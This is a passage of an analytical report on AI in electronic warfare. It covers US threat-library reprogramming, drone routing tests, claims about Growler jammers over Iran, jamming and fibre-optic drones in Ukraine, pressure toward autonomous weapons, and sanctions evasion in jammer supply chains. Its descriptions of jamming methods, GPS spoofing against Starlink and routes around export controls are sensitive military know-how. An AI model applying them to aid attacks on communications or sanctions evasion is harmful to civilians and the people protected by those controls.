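In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that US forces were testing and evaluating some cognitive tools but that full operational use "has not happened yet". The public record of ARC's progress ends at closed-loop testing, and it is unclear whether any of its software was ever installed on a combat aircraft. Vedula and colleagues class BLADE and ARC as adaptive EW, which they consider a stepping stone to cognitive EW, although DARPA described both as learning from the threat.

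### Why updating a threat library takes so long

Progress has been slow partly because a jamming algorithm is only one piece of a long process. Vedula and colleagues interviewed the people who update US Air Force threat libraries about how long each step takes. Gathering and analysing the intelligence on one emitter takes about a month on average, and writing the new library entry takes about six months. If an F-16's main flight software also has to change, that typically takes 12 months of programming and another 12 of testing.

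Even if an AI system could write the new F-16 software instantly, the Air Force would still spend about a year testing it. Loading a finished update onto the aircraft takes about 48 hours, even in an emergency. The study concludes that automating one step mostly shifts the delay to the next, because so many of the other steps depend on scarce specialists, approvals or computers.

Programmers sometimes put a workaround in the library to avoid changing the flight software. The entry makes the aircraft respond as they want until a proper fix is ready. This saves time at first, but a later software update can conflict with the workaround, and engineers then have to test both together.

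Some threats allow far more than seconds for a response. In peacetime, the Air Force can take a year or more to produce an update for an old radar that rarely changes, but it needs one within weeks or months for an advanced radar that can adapt. During a conflict, hours or days may be enough against a weaker opponent, but not against the most agile radars. The researchers note that people could instead share intelligence and coordinate the attack themselves, which might take a few dozen minutes. An automatic system that needed an hour would be slower than this manual approach.

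They identify four technologies that an aircraft would need to reprogram itself in flight:

- **Cognitive EW algorithms** would recognise the threat and choose a response.
- **Data pipelines** would collect recordings, put them in a common format and deliver them to the people and programs that need them.
- **Modular flight software** would let engineers replace one function without disturbing the rest. The study recommends containerised microservices, small programs that each come packaged with everything they need to run.
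- **High-performance computers on board** would run the algorithms within the aircraft's limits on size, weight and electrical power.

Each EW system measures signals a little differently, so a recording from one aircraft may not match a library entry that came from another. Software for comparing them makes many errors, which analysts correct by hand. In the newer version of the Air Force database, one entry for contact information contains a scanned business card. The developers of Angry Kitten, the jammer that imitates enemy systems, have made some progress on the format problem with a common language for describing jamming techniques. This language might eventually let programmers write one library entry for many kinds of aircraft.

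Modular software matters because a change to one function can currently require a new round of security and safety checks on the whole aircraft, which delays updates. A quicker alternative is to add adaptive EW as an app on top of the existing flight software. The researchers recommend this for the near term, but they warn that the old software would still limit the app's capabilities and that every update to that software might require changes to the app.

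The researchers also advise against starting in fighter cockpits. Their preferred testbeds include the RC-135 Rivet Joint, a large listening aircraft, and the Navy's EA-18G Growler, where learning software could help the crew sort out ambiguous signals while collecting real recordings for later training. On a maturity scale that runs up to 9 for widespread commercial use, they put cognitive EW in the middle because nobody had yet fielded the algorithms or trained them on substantial real-world data. Their research dates from 2021, but the trade press gave a similar assessment in 2025.

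### The L3Harris and Shield AI flight test

The American companies L3Harris and Shield AI have since tested several of these pieces together. L3Harris (2026) announced a "breakthrough in autonomous electronic warfare" in March after a simulation that included real hardware. L3Harris supplied DiSCO, software that combines signal reports from many sensors into one picture of the spectrum, and Shield AI supplied Hivemind, software that flies drones without a pilot. In the simulation, the drones used the picture to find safe zones and manoeuvre through them.

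A live flight-range test followed, which L3Harris (2026) announced on July 16. Several drones carried Deceptor, a compact EW payload built on software-defined hardware. They detected and characterised signals that the companies call unknown threats, and passed the data through DiSCO. Hivemind, running on an L3Harris drone called Green Wolf, then guided the following drones along a safe route, and no operator intervened.

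The drones in this test therefore responded by changing route. Green Wolf has equipment for electronic attack, but L3Harris did not report any jamming. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, nevertheless reported that the drones detect and "neutralise" threats, which implies that they disable radars rather than fly around them.

Rerouting can still be very useful, because a drone that stays outside a missile battery's range survives without defeating the battery's radar, and a wrong guess about the best jamming signal can't hurt it. But the announcement omits most of what an outside engineer would want to know: how many emitters were on the range, how different they were from anything in the software's training data or library, how often the drones misidentified them, and how long the sequence took. It also doesn't show that any software learned during the flight. A program with fixed rules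 could choose a new route when a sensor detects a threat, as a car's navigation system does when it receives a traffic report. The test counts as a successful trial of autonomous sensing and routing, but it doesn't show whether the same drones could invent a jamming signal that works.

### The Growler and the 2026 war with Iran

The strongest claims about AI jammers in combat concern the Growler, a US Navy fighter built for electronic attack. Defense One's *Navy EA-18Gs over Iran, Venezuela show rise in aerial electronic attack* (2026) reported that Growlers from two aircraft carriers used jammers and missiles against Iranian radars, communications and air defence batteries. It added that AI and machine learning are "said to be a growing element" of the aircraft's electronic attack, allowing it to analyse hostile signals faster and tailor jamming noise to them.

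The article's author, Andrew Dardine, is an analyst at the market research firm Forecast International. He had already used nearly the same wording in *A Multi-Billion Dollar “Ghost” and the Rise of Electronic Attack* (2026), published on the firm's site. That version also says the Growler transmits its tailored noise "instantly". Neither article names a source for the claim, so together they amount to one analyst's account. Neither says that a learning algorithm chose a particular response over Iran, although a reader could easily get that impression.

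Contract records make the claim less likely. *Upgrading Electronic Attack Capabilities on the Growler* (Frawley, 2019) traced the Navy's machine-learning project for the Growler, Reactive Electronic Attack Measures, to a contract with Northrop Grumman worth about $7 million. The function is now part of a larger modernisation, Growler Block II, which Janes describes as still in development. In March 2026 the Navy placed a $60.1 million order with Boeing for avionics and testing in the first phase of that upgrade. Boeing should finish the work by February 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026).

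The March 2026 order for this work suggests that the finished function had not yet reached the whole fleet. These records don't rule out that the Navy had put an early version on a few aircraft or used a secret system from another programme.

Officials have openly discussed other uses of AI in the war on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video message that AI tools were helping his forces to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", RTÉ reported. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* focuses on Maven, a system that helps commanders identify targets and choose weapons to attack them. Neither source supports the unconfirmed claim that US jammers used machine learning to choose their responses during the war.

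The Growler's newest jammer, the Next Generation Jammer, is a family of pods that hang under the aircraft, each covering part of the spectrum. NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys aircraft, has declared the Mid-Band pod operational, and a squadron aboard the carrier Abraham Lincoln has used it in combat. The Low-Band pod is still in development, and according to Forecast International the High-Band pod has neither funding nor a schedule. The aircraft can aim narrow, powerful beams at several targets at once because the antennas steer electronically and the transmitters use gallium nitride, a material that handles high power well.

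These hardware improvements could explain good results over Iran without any learning software, so such results provide very little evidence about the algorithm in the pod. A narrower beam raises the antenna gain and therefore the jamming-to-signal ratio, however the jamming signal was chosen. The Growlers also fired missiles at radars, and a radar that stops transmitting may have been jammed, destroyed or switched off by a frightened crew.

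Equipment can be in service without having been shown to work as intended. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that the Navy released new software for the Growler and its sister aircraft in September 2024 before completing the operational tests.

Other American projects show a similar gap between the equipment and the AI. The Army has issued limited numbers of a portable listening and jamming set, the TLS BCT Manpack, since 2024, but an article in Military & Aerospace Electronics describes it without mentioning AI. The article says that a vehicle-mounted system in development will use AI for rapid reprogramming. In 2024 the Air Force awarded the Southwest Research Institute in Texas a $6.4 million research contract for algorithms that identify radars missing from the library, much the same problem that ARC had taken up twelve years earlier.

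### India's planned jammer

India has announced the Smart Communication Jammer System, a jammer for use against adaptive radios. According to The Tribune, the defence research organisation DRDO has written requirements for the system and is looking for Indian companies to help design and build it. The project is therefore at an earlier stage than the headline "DRDO develops jammer" suggests.

The jammer is required to cover every direction and all frequencies from 30 to 6,000 MHz, have a range of 20 km, and cope with radios that hop up to 2,000 times a second. At that rate, a radio stays on each frequency for half a millisecond, compared with up to 10 milliseconds for a SINCGARS set.

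Signal travel takes up part of that half millisecond. If two radios are close together and 20 km from the jammer, their signal takes about 0.07 milliseconds to reach it, and the jamming takes just as long to travel back. That leaves the jammer less than 0.4 milliseconds to find the new frequency and start transmitting, and everything the radio sends in the meantime gets through. Moving the jammer closer helps a little, but predicting the next hop would help much more, if the hops follow a pattern.

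The Tribune's article says that the radios India wants to jam use AI. It does not say whether the jammer itself will learn, and a fast receiver with fixed rules might meet much of the specification.

### Chinese claims about AI and radio propagation

In April 2026 a team led by Li Fukai, an engineer at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, published a paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* on combining AI with models of how radio waves travel. According to The Star's *‘New form of war’*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, the researchers argue that this could make military radars and communications faster and more resistant to jamming.

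In experiments at the National University of Defence Technology, an AI-designed signal meant to confuse jammers reportedly cut the error rate under strong jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and nearly quadrupled the amount of data delivered. Both results depend on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which the newspaper doesn't give. It also doesn't identify the older system used for comparison or say whether the jammer could adapt. A large improvement is easy to obtain over a poor baseline, such as the fixed-power radio in the simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues.

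Another claim is that AI could help the Chinese military set up a radio link over 5,000 km without a satellite. Shortwave operators have covered thousands of kilometres for about a century by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, but the best frequency changes with the time of day and solar activity. Li's team says that AI can predict it hours in advance using sensors on the ground and in space. Such a link would be valuable in a war in which both sides jam satellites, though the newspaper reports no test of one.

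A third result comes from field tests of antennas that use reinforcement learning to steer their beams. Data rates for 5G users at the edge of a cell rose by more than 25%. This figure may well be right, but it comes from a phone network, where handsets report how well they are receiving and no enemy interferes. The researchers expect the result to extend to drones and warships in a contested area, but these tests did not show that.

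All of this is research, and most of it concerns protecting China's own links rather than attacking others'. Li's team seems to have gathered results from several projects to make a case for the field. As part of that case, the team points out that US warships and early-warning aircraft already carry devices that monitor radio conditions in real time.

Claims that Russian systems use AI need particular care, because a radar that its crew can reprogram may look from outside like one that learns. When American F-35s failed to identify an S-300 battery in 2022, for example, the battery's crew might have switched to a mode that engineers had prepared years before, which would not require AI. An unfamiliar signal is weak evidence of a learning system. The software from a captured jammer would be much better evidence.

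### Incentives to overstate

Most of the public information about these systems comes from organizations with something to gain from it. L3Harris makes the drone, the payload and the spectrum software in its July test, and its announcement includes praise from executives of both companies but no measurements. Research institutes in both China and the United States compete for state money. Defence ministries may want to deter an opponent or persuade a parliament to approve funding. Even the RAND study, which openly describes the Air Force's failings, was done for the Air Force and recommended more investment in the technology.

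Journalists sometimes infer that a system exists because it would be useful. In 2020, The War Zone's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves* discussed NEMESIS, a secretive US Navy programme for coordinating deception across many ships, aircraft and decoys. The article called it "very plausible, if not probable" that NEMESIS relied on cognitive EW, because it was hard to imagine such a network working without it. That is a reasonable guess about what engineers would want, but it isn't evidence that NEMESIS uses cognitive EW.

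Imprecise terms make exaggeration easier. Karen Haigh, a specialist in cognitive EW, complained on a podcast in March 2026 that the media treat machine learning and AI as the same thing. According to JED's *FTCN Replay How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026), she also warned that institutional barriers were slowing the technology's adoption. Her warning, made while US forces were operating against Iran, suggests that learning jammers were not yet routine.

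Routine administrative records about military trials and fielded systems deserve more trust than announcements. Officials have little reason to invent a 2029 delivery date or a search for industrial partners, because neither improves anyone's reputation.

A state with an effective learning jammer would have good reason to hide it, since an opponent who knew about it could start switching frequencies at random or feed it misleading signals. Some working systems may therefore be missing from the public record. But states can also keep failures secret, so the lack of public evidence for a fielded learning jammer is not a sign that one exists.

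## Battlefield observation in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have been jamming each other's weapons since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and each side changes its equipment once the other's jammers start to work. Compared with a simulation or range trial, the war is therefore a harder test of whether AI makes control of the spectrum more valuable. But it can't cleanly isolate the effect of AI, because nobody can fight the same battle both with and without it.

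### Excalibur shells and satellite navigation

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. Kyiv Post put its range at up to 50 km and its accuracy at about 4 metres. According to RUSI, 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukrainian gunners began using them, and most of the misses happened because the troops who called for fire gave the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, at the height of Ukraine's offensive, only 6% hit their targets. RUSI attributes the fall to Russian EW.

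Ukrainian reports described by the New York Times give a lower starting point. They cover nearly 3,000 shells that American-made howitzers fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, the hit rate peaked at 55% and fell to 7% in July and 6% in August, while the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The 70% figure probably refers to the shell's first months in 2022, before this count began. The matching 6% figure may come from the same Ukrainian data, so it may not be independent confirmation. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal cites confidential Ukrainian assessments that the technology, in its existing versions, had "lost its potential", and Ukraine's military stopped using the shell.

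The episode is strong evidence that control of the spectrum was already valuable, but not that AI contributed to it. GPS satellites transmit weak signals on fixed, published frequencies, so a jammer can interfere with them without machine learning.

RUSI infers that EW is now a job for the whole army. In Ukraine, companies now have their own EW equipment, and RUSI recommends that the British Army provide roughly one software-defined radio for EW per platoon. It bases this on observations in Ukraine, Israel and elsewhere between 2021 and 2024, and on interviews with engineers and operators in several countries. It also says that algorithms may in some cases allow four radios to work together, with one jamming while the other three track changes in the enemy's signal so that the jamming can follow it.

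GMLRS rockets carry inertial navigation, which estimates position from the weapon's own movements, as a backup to satellite navigation. The backup helps only partly, and EW still plays a significant role against the rockets near the front, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Errors in the target coordinates also remain a problem, so jamming does not explain every miss.

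### Jamming drone links

A small drone normally uses radio signals to find its position from satellites, receive commands from its pilot, and send video back. An enemy can jam any of these signals.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), published by the French foreign policy institute Ifri with support from a NATO command, traces the contest between drones and jammers. In spring 2022, Ukrainian troops used commercial Mavic quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia brought up large truck-mounted jammers, and the Ukrainians responded with signal amplifiers and remote antennas. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target, arrived in early 2023. Over the following months, jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg, many light enough for a soldier to carry.

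Drone builders then moved to other frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and engineers. In 2023 the drones worked mainly in two bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz. A jammer that spread its power evenly over that range would put about an eighteenth as much on any one frequency as it would if it covered only a 50 MHz stretch containing both old bands. EW units would need many more jammers to keep up, and Molloy found persistent gaps in their coverage along the front.

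Video links also changed from analogue to digital. With an analogue feed, anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could see what the pilot saw and work out where the drone was heading. Many digital links hop between frequencies, which makes them harder to intercept and to jam.

The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, from December 2026, shows that soldiers still do much of the adaptation that cognitive EW is supposed to automate. A Ukrainian EW officer with the call sign Secret noticed that some Russian drones turned back when his unit jammed them and came forward again when it stopped. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit could keep a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent drones a false command to reconnect to their operator, after which they fell to the ground. Secret says a method like this can stop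 working overnight when Russian engineers change the software.

Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that both sides increasingly use AI as they jump between frequencies. Its most detailed example is Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams and spoofs satellite navigation. At the end of 2024, Lima's operators found that Russian drones and missiles were carrying antenna arrays that detect the direction of the jamming and cancel it within fractions of a second. In the simplest case, an array with n elements can cancel up to n − 1 jammers in different directions. The Russians went from 4 elements to 8, 16 and then 32 in response to Lima's updates, which in this simple case raises the limit from 3 jammers to 31. Lima's makers and its military operators worked around the clock for three months on the first update.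 The software on both sides reacts very quickly, but human engineers redesign it, so its speed is not evidence that it learns.

Jammers seem to work well against the drones they can affect. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the newspaper that EW suppresses 70% to 95% of the radio-controlled drones detected in his team's sector. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, reports about 7,500 successes against more than 11,500 detected drones, or 65%, and says it confirmed them by intercepting the drones' video. Both the officer and the company have an interest in reporting high numbers. Their figures also exclude drones the sensors missed, and drones that transmit nothing are the hardest to detect by radio.

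### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal that an enemy could jam or use to find the drone or its pilot.

Molloy dates the first documented use to 7 March 2024, when the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, reported that Russian FPV drones were flying on cables. Ukrainians copied the idea about a week later. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but that cable at $1,000 for 500 metres made it far too expensive. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine struggled to scale up production, while Russia increased its own from November 2024.

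In January 2026 these drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 km. Later reports put the range at 40 to 50 km, and up to 65 km for some Russian models. The heavy cable spool reduces the explosives the drone can carry and makes it slower and clumsier. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, and Ukrainian soldiers shot down many of the drones with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, so much discarded cable covered the ground that it wrapped around the wheels and tracks of vehicles.

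Armies use fibre-optic drones widely despite these drawbacks. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. If a Russian unit's jammer stopped 90% of radio-controlled drones and no fibre-optic ones, this shift alone would cut the share of all drones it stops from 72% to 27%.

Jamming still matters, even though fibre-optic drones are immune to it. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone to find and destroy the enemy's EW station before the other FPV drones follow. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, similarly reports that Russian forces systematically seek out and attack Ukrainian EW positions and drone pilots, using fibre-optic drones among other weapons. Their use of unjammable drones against EW positions suggests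 that they still see jamming as a threat.

### Machine vision for the last stretch

The other way to deal with a jammed link is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. This takes a camera and a small computer alongside the drone's usual flight controls. The pilot flies by radio, selects a target on the screen and waits for the software to lock on. The software then finds the target in each new image and corrects the course, so the drone can still reach it if the link is lost.

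Simple target trackers follow a patch of contrast and need no training. More advanced ones use machine learning to distinguish types of objects, which helps them stay locked on a target in cluttered surroundings. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people in Ukraine use "AI" for both. They write that even modest navigation and aiming algorithms raised hit rates against moving vehicles in 2024, but they don't quantify the gain.

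NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. Its software takes over for the last 500 metres. In a test outside Kyiv, the pilot locked on to a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car. The test was a manufacturer's demonstration, so it does not show how often the drone succeeds under fire.

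A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, enough to cross the zone that small front-line jammers protect. Ukraine's Azov Brigade makes jammers with a range of several hundred yards. A Russian jammer with the same range would start to affect this drone only after its software had taken over from the pilot. To stop the drone, the jammer would have to cut the link before the pilot selected a target. Because signal power falls with the square of the distance, a jammer just strong enough to stop a drone at 250 metres would need 16 times the power to stop it at 1 km, other things being equal.

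The earlier part of the flight is still exposed to jamming. If the target is 10 km away, the pilot needs the link for the first 9.5 km. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a June article in the Norwegian engineering press, reported that pilots still flew the drones manually until the final approach. An executive at the German drone maker Quantum Systems told the Wall Street Journal that AI has some way to go before drones can reliably navigate long distances over terrain on their own.

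### The contest over Kyiv

Drones controlled by cable can't reach a city hundreds of kilometres away, so Russia attacks such targets with Shahed drones, an Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. In autumn 2026, the contest over these drones went through several rounds in about three months.

Beskrestnov, now a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, estimated that jamming diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn. Dima (2026) cites this estimate in *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești*, a Romanian article based on reporting by the Spanish news agency EFE. According to the article, Russia switched to radio control, which let operators steer the drones in real time, and its attacks on bridges and depots in October became more effective. Ukraine then built a second system to jam those radio links.

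On 2 December, after a day of strikes on Kyiv, Beskrestnov said that the two systems had blocked both satellite guidance and radio control. The drones that still reached the city were therefore attacking it practically "at random" under their own guidance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. If he is right, jamming still protects a particular depot or power station by making the drones less accurate, but it does much less to protect the city's residents.

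His phrase "autonomous guidance" doesn't specify how much AI is involved, since a drone that only holds its course after losing all signals is also guiding itself. But Ukraine's military intelligence has documented a system called Susanin on a recent version of the drone. Susanin compares pictures of the ground with stored images to navigate without satellites. The Kyiv Independent adds that some Gerans can continue towards a target a pilot has selected after jamming cuts the link. So far these functions mostly let the drone carry out a human decision without a signal.

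### AI and the value of the spectrum

AI arguably makes the spectrum more valuable, partly because more equipment now depends on it. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused less than 10% of casualties at the front in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025. Here, AI is used mostly to sort information. Ukraine's Delta system and software from the American company Palantir search drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls for targets, which cuts the time for some decisions from days to minutes. Because such software can search more video than analysts could watch, each additional camera is useful, and each one usually needs a link that the enemy can jam or trace.

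Drones that work together also need to communicate. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained its software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, but units using it typically fly only three to eight drones at once. Soldiers are cautious about larger groups partly because jamming makes it hard to keep the drones connected and because more drones can saturate the network. Better AI increases the demand for spectrum here, but the shortage of reliable links limits what the AI can do.

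The claim that AI already speeds up the contest between jammers and radios has less support. One of Molloy's interviewees said that changes now come every week, but engineers and soldiers make most of the changes that witnesses describe. Ukrainian researchers told Kostiuk and colleagues that the country must plan for cognitive EW because its present low-cost systems may soon fail to keep up. This suggests that cognitive EW systems were not yet common at the front.

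A weapon that needs no radio link gives a jammer nothing to attack. The evidence better supports the view that fibre-optic drones have weakened EW than that they have made it obsolete. Kostiuk and colleagues make both claims in the same study. They write in their summary that the drones made the EW arms race obsolete, but elsewhere they say that cables have "partially neutralized" EW equipment and call EW essential for survival and manoeuvre. The Ukrainian firm December1 sells thousands of jammers a month, up from dozens in 2024, according to Mint, so demand grew rapidly while fibre-optic drones were spreading.

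Autonomy also works better for attack than for reconnaissance. An attack drone no longer needs a communications link just before it strikes, but a reconnaissance drone is of little use until its pictures reach the people who need them. If it sends them by radio, an enemy can still jam the link, even if the drone flies itself.

According to RUSI, commanders on both sides want to jam enemy drones but also want video from their own, and strong jamming often blocks both. They therefore tend to reduce jamming for certain periods. The two sides also operate their drones on frequencies so close together that neither can easily jam the other without disrupting its own. An army whose weapons did not need radio links would have less reason to hold back, so autonomy could lead to more jamming, even as it made each jammer less useful against the most advanced drones. This is a deduction that observers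 have not documented in Ukraine.

On balance, the war shows that control of the spectrum is very valuable, but AI is not the main reason. Russian jammers defeated Excalibur shells without any known use of AI, and fiber-optic cable has done more than any algorithm to protect drones from jamming. Machine vision has reduced the value of jamming close to the target, while AI that processes video has probably raised the value of the data links further back. Observers have not measured these two effects well enough to tell which is larger.

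### How jamming encourages autonomous weapons

Jamming gives armies a reason to move decisions from the pilot to the drone. If the link fails just before impact, software can complete the approach. If it fails earlier, the drone must also navigate on its own. If it fails before the pilot has seen a target, the drone must select one itself or be wasted. Armies can therefore end up with autonomous weapons without having planned to, because each change solves a practical problem left by the previous one.

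Armies in Ukraine already use software for the final approach and, increasingly, for navigation. The main concern in international talks on autonomous weapons is software that chooses targets without a human, but Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI had served "mainly as an enabler rather than an independent decision-maker", and that human operators kept control over lethal decisions. Parts of the technology for choosing targets do exist. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, can recognise up to 64 types of military target and send their coordinates under jamming. To act without a human, it would also need permission to attack what it recognises, and enough reliability to make that sensible.

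Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, "we've lost". He argues that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. He sells such systems, and his comparison exaggerates the delay in his own product, whose pilot needs only a moment to select a target. Slow approval at headquarters is a separate problem, which software can reduce by sorting information, without choosing whom to kill. His argument is stronger when jamming prevents any human from seeing the target in time.

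Fibre-optic cables were also a response to jamming, but they keep a pilot in control until impact. The National Guard's move to 70% fibre-optic drones shows that armies under heavy jamming don't always turn to autonomy, at least when a cheaper and more reliable solution is available. Valle reports that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Officers have good reason to keep a drone away from their own troops if they cannot predict what it will attack.

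The pressure is likely to be greatest where cables cannot reach, as with the long-range drones over Kyiv. A specialist in Ukraine's military intelligence told The Kyiv Independent that he worries most about swarms in which each drone searches for, chooses and strikes a target on its own. In a single night, Russia can already launch hundreds of drones whose software follows a target after a pilot selects it. Removing the pilot would require better recognition software, but not a new kind of aircraft.

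### Secrecy, interested witnesses and a single war

Mint notes that it can be hard to tell whether EW or a fault in flight brought down a missile, and Ukraine won't say how often EW is responsible. Night Watch, the unit that operates Lima, says Lima's false signals made two ballistic missiles fall into the Dnipro river and a hypersonic Kinzhal break up in the air. Several Ukrainian and Western experts consider such results possible, but that doesn't confirm these cases. EFE's estimate that Ukraine intercepts about 87% of Russian drones combines jamming with guns, missiles and interceptors, so it doesn't show how much jamming contributes.

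As with the military trials, most of the people who know the details have something to gain. Ukraine is short of imported air defence missiles, which gives its officials a reason both to praise the jamming and to stress its limits. Most accounts of Russia's forces come from Ukrainians. Kostiuk and colleagues add that some companies refused to be interviewed or share technical data, and that tactical lessons can become outdated within weeks. Their finding that humans keep control over lethal decisions covers 2022 to 2025, so it may understate the autonomy in use at the end of 2026.

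The conditions of this war also affect what works in it. Neither side controls the air, and the front has been fairly stable for much of the war, which suits short-range drones and makes a 20 km cable practical. Watling warns that NATO forces preparing to retake ground should not automatically copy Ukrainian units holding a defensive line. A war over the western Pacific would involve ships and aircraft hundreds of kilometres apart, too far for cables to connect them, and a missile's software would have to guide it for far more than the last 500 metres.

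## Investigations of transfers to Russia and Iran

Russia's forces have learned a great deal about jamming in Ukraine, and Iran has good reason to want their equipment and experience. A government can import finished jammers, components such as chips, or the test instruments that engineers need to build jammers. It can also obtain know-how and software, which rarely appear in customs records. Investigators have good evidence on transfers of instruments and chips, but much weaker evidence on transfers of finished jammers.

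### Western test instruments in Russia

The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, used customs data to track spectrum analysers and signal generators. A spectrum analyser measures which frequencies are in use and how strong each signal is. A signal generator produces a precisely controlled radio signal. Engineers need both instruments to develop an advanced jammer and check that it transmits as intended. Mobile network engineers also use them, so they are typical dual-use products.

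In 2023 Russia imported $38 million worth of these instruments made by Keysight in the United States, Rohde & Schwarz in Germany and AnaPico in Switzerland. In 2024 it imported $12 million worth, or roughly 280 devices at an average price of about $43,000. The most expensive was a Keysight analyser covering 10 MHz to 67 GHz, for which a Russian company paid half a million dollars.

Russian resellers with large revenues and almost no fixed assets ordered the instruments from trading companies in China and Hong Kong. Dipaul, the largest buyer in 2023, got nearly half its imports from Tyranhe Technology, a shell company with no website or phone number. RM-Invest, the largest buyer in 2024, had previously specialised in medical equipment. It made only two purchases, both large batches of Keysight instruments from the same Hong Kong trader.

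Some of the 2023 trade was legal. The United States banned exports of signal generators to Russia in February 2023 and of spectrum analysers in May, and the EU followed in June and December. The lower total for 2024 is not good evidence that these bans worked, because the data may not cover the whole year. The figures for Dipaul, for example, stop in May 2024.

Russia's dependence on foreign instruments is clearer. NPP Gamma, which works on information security for Russia's interior ministry and security service, counted the spectrum analysers that Russian concerns bought in 2023. Of these, 669 (92%) were imported and 57 were made in Russia.

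The evidence linking these instruments to particular jammers is weaker. Leonid Dmitriev, a military expert, told The Insider that Russian EW systems such as the Borisoglebsk-2 and the Murmansk-BN widely use Keysight analysers, but the investigation cites no parts from a captured jammer to support this. For another system, the Zhitel, Dmitriev said only that a Keysight noise generator would suit it well.

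Many front-line jammers do not need such equipment. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, described trench jammers as noise generators with a single adjustable setting. Precise instruments matter more for systems that copy radar pulses or follow frequency-hopping radios. The Insider concludes that Chinese manufacturers cannot supply equipment of this quality, but it also names three Chinese makers among the foreign brands. Russian engineers could probably switch to Chinese instruments for less demanding work.

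### Chips in captured equipment

A chip from captured equipment links a supplier to a weapon more firmly than a customs record does, because investigators can read its markings. For example, the jam-cancelling antenna arrays on Russia's Shahed drones used to contain a Kintex-7, a field-programmable gate array from the American company Xilinx. *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Lamson and Notte, 2025) reports that recent versions have a chip from the Beijing Microelectronics Technology Institute instead. Cutting off the American part would therefore do little to stop production of this antenna.

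This kind of antenna resists jamming rather than causing it, so the finding is better evidence about the supply route than about what Russian jammers contain. But jammers also use field-programmable gate arrays, and a supplier that can replace the chip in an antenna could probably replace one in a jammer.

Iran has passed similar anti-jamming devices to allied militias in Iraq and Lebanon. Tollast, an analyst quoted in Resilience Media's *Countering Iran's UAS swarms 'requires compressing the kill chain'*, infers that Iran had foreign help, because it has no advanced microelectronics industry. He notes that the critical electronics in Russia's versions come from China. His inference is reasonable, but a chip recovered from one of the militias' drones would be better evidence.

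### The disruption of Starlink in January 2026

Protests spread across Iran at the end of December 2025, and on 8 January the government cut the country off from the internet. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that most traffic stopped within just over two hours. One of the few remaining connections was Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. According to activists cited by Lawfare, Iranians had about 50,000 terminals, all of them illegal.

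Starlink's satellites fly about 550 km up and cross the sky within minutes, so a terminal has to keep steering a narrow beam from one to the next. To aim correctly, it needs its position, which it normally gets from GPS. An attacker can jam Starlink's own frequencies, or jam or spoof GPS so that the terminal aims badly. GPS is easier to attack because its signals are weak.

The most detailed technical evidence comes from a single Starlink terminal. The technology expert Nariman Gharib published its debug data, which bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes. The terminal was receiving signals from 18 GPS satellites, but its software was ignoring them. It lost 20% to 22% of its data packets over five minutes, compared with less than 1% in normal use, and in 24 minutes it never held a stable connection. Its beam was off by 1 to 1.2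 degrees, which would put the centre of the beam about 10 km from a satellite directly overhead.

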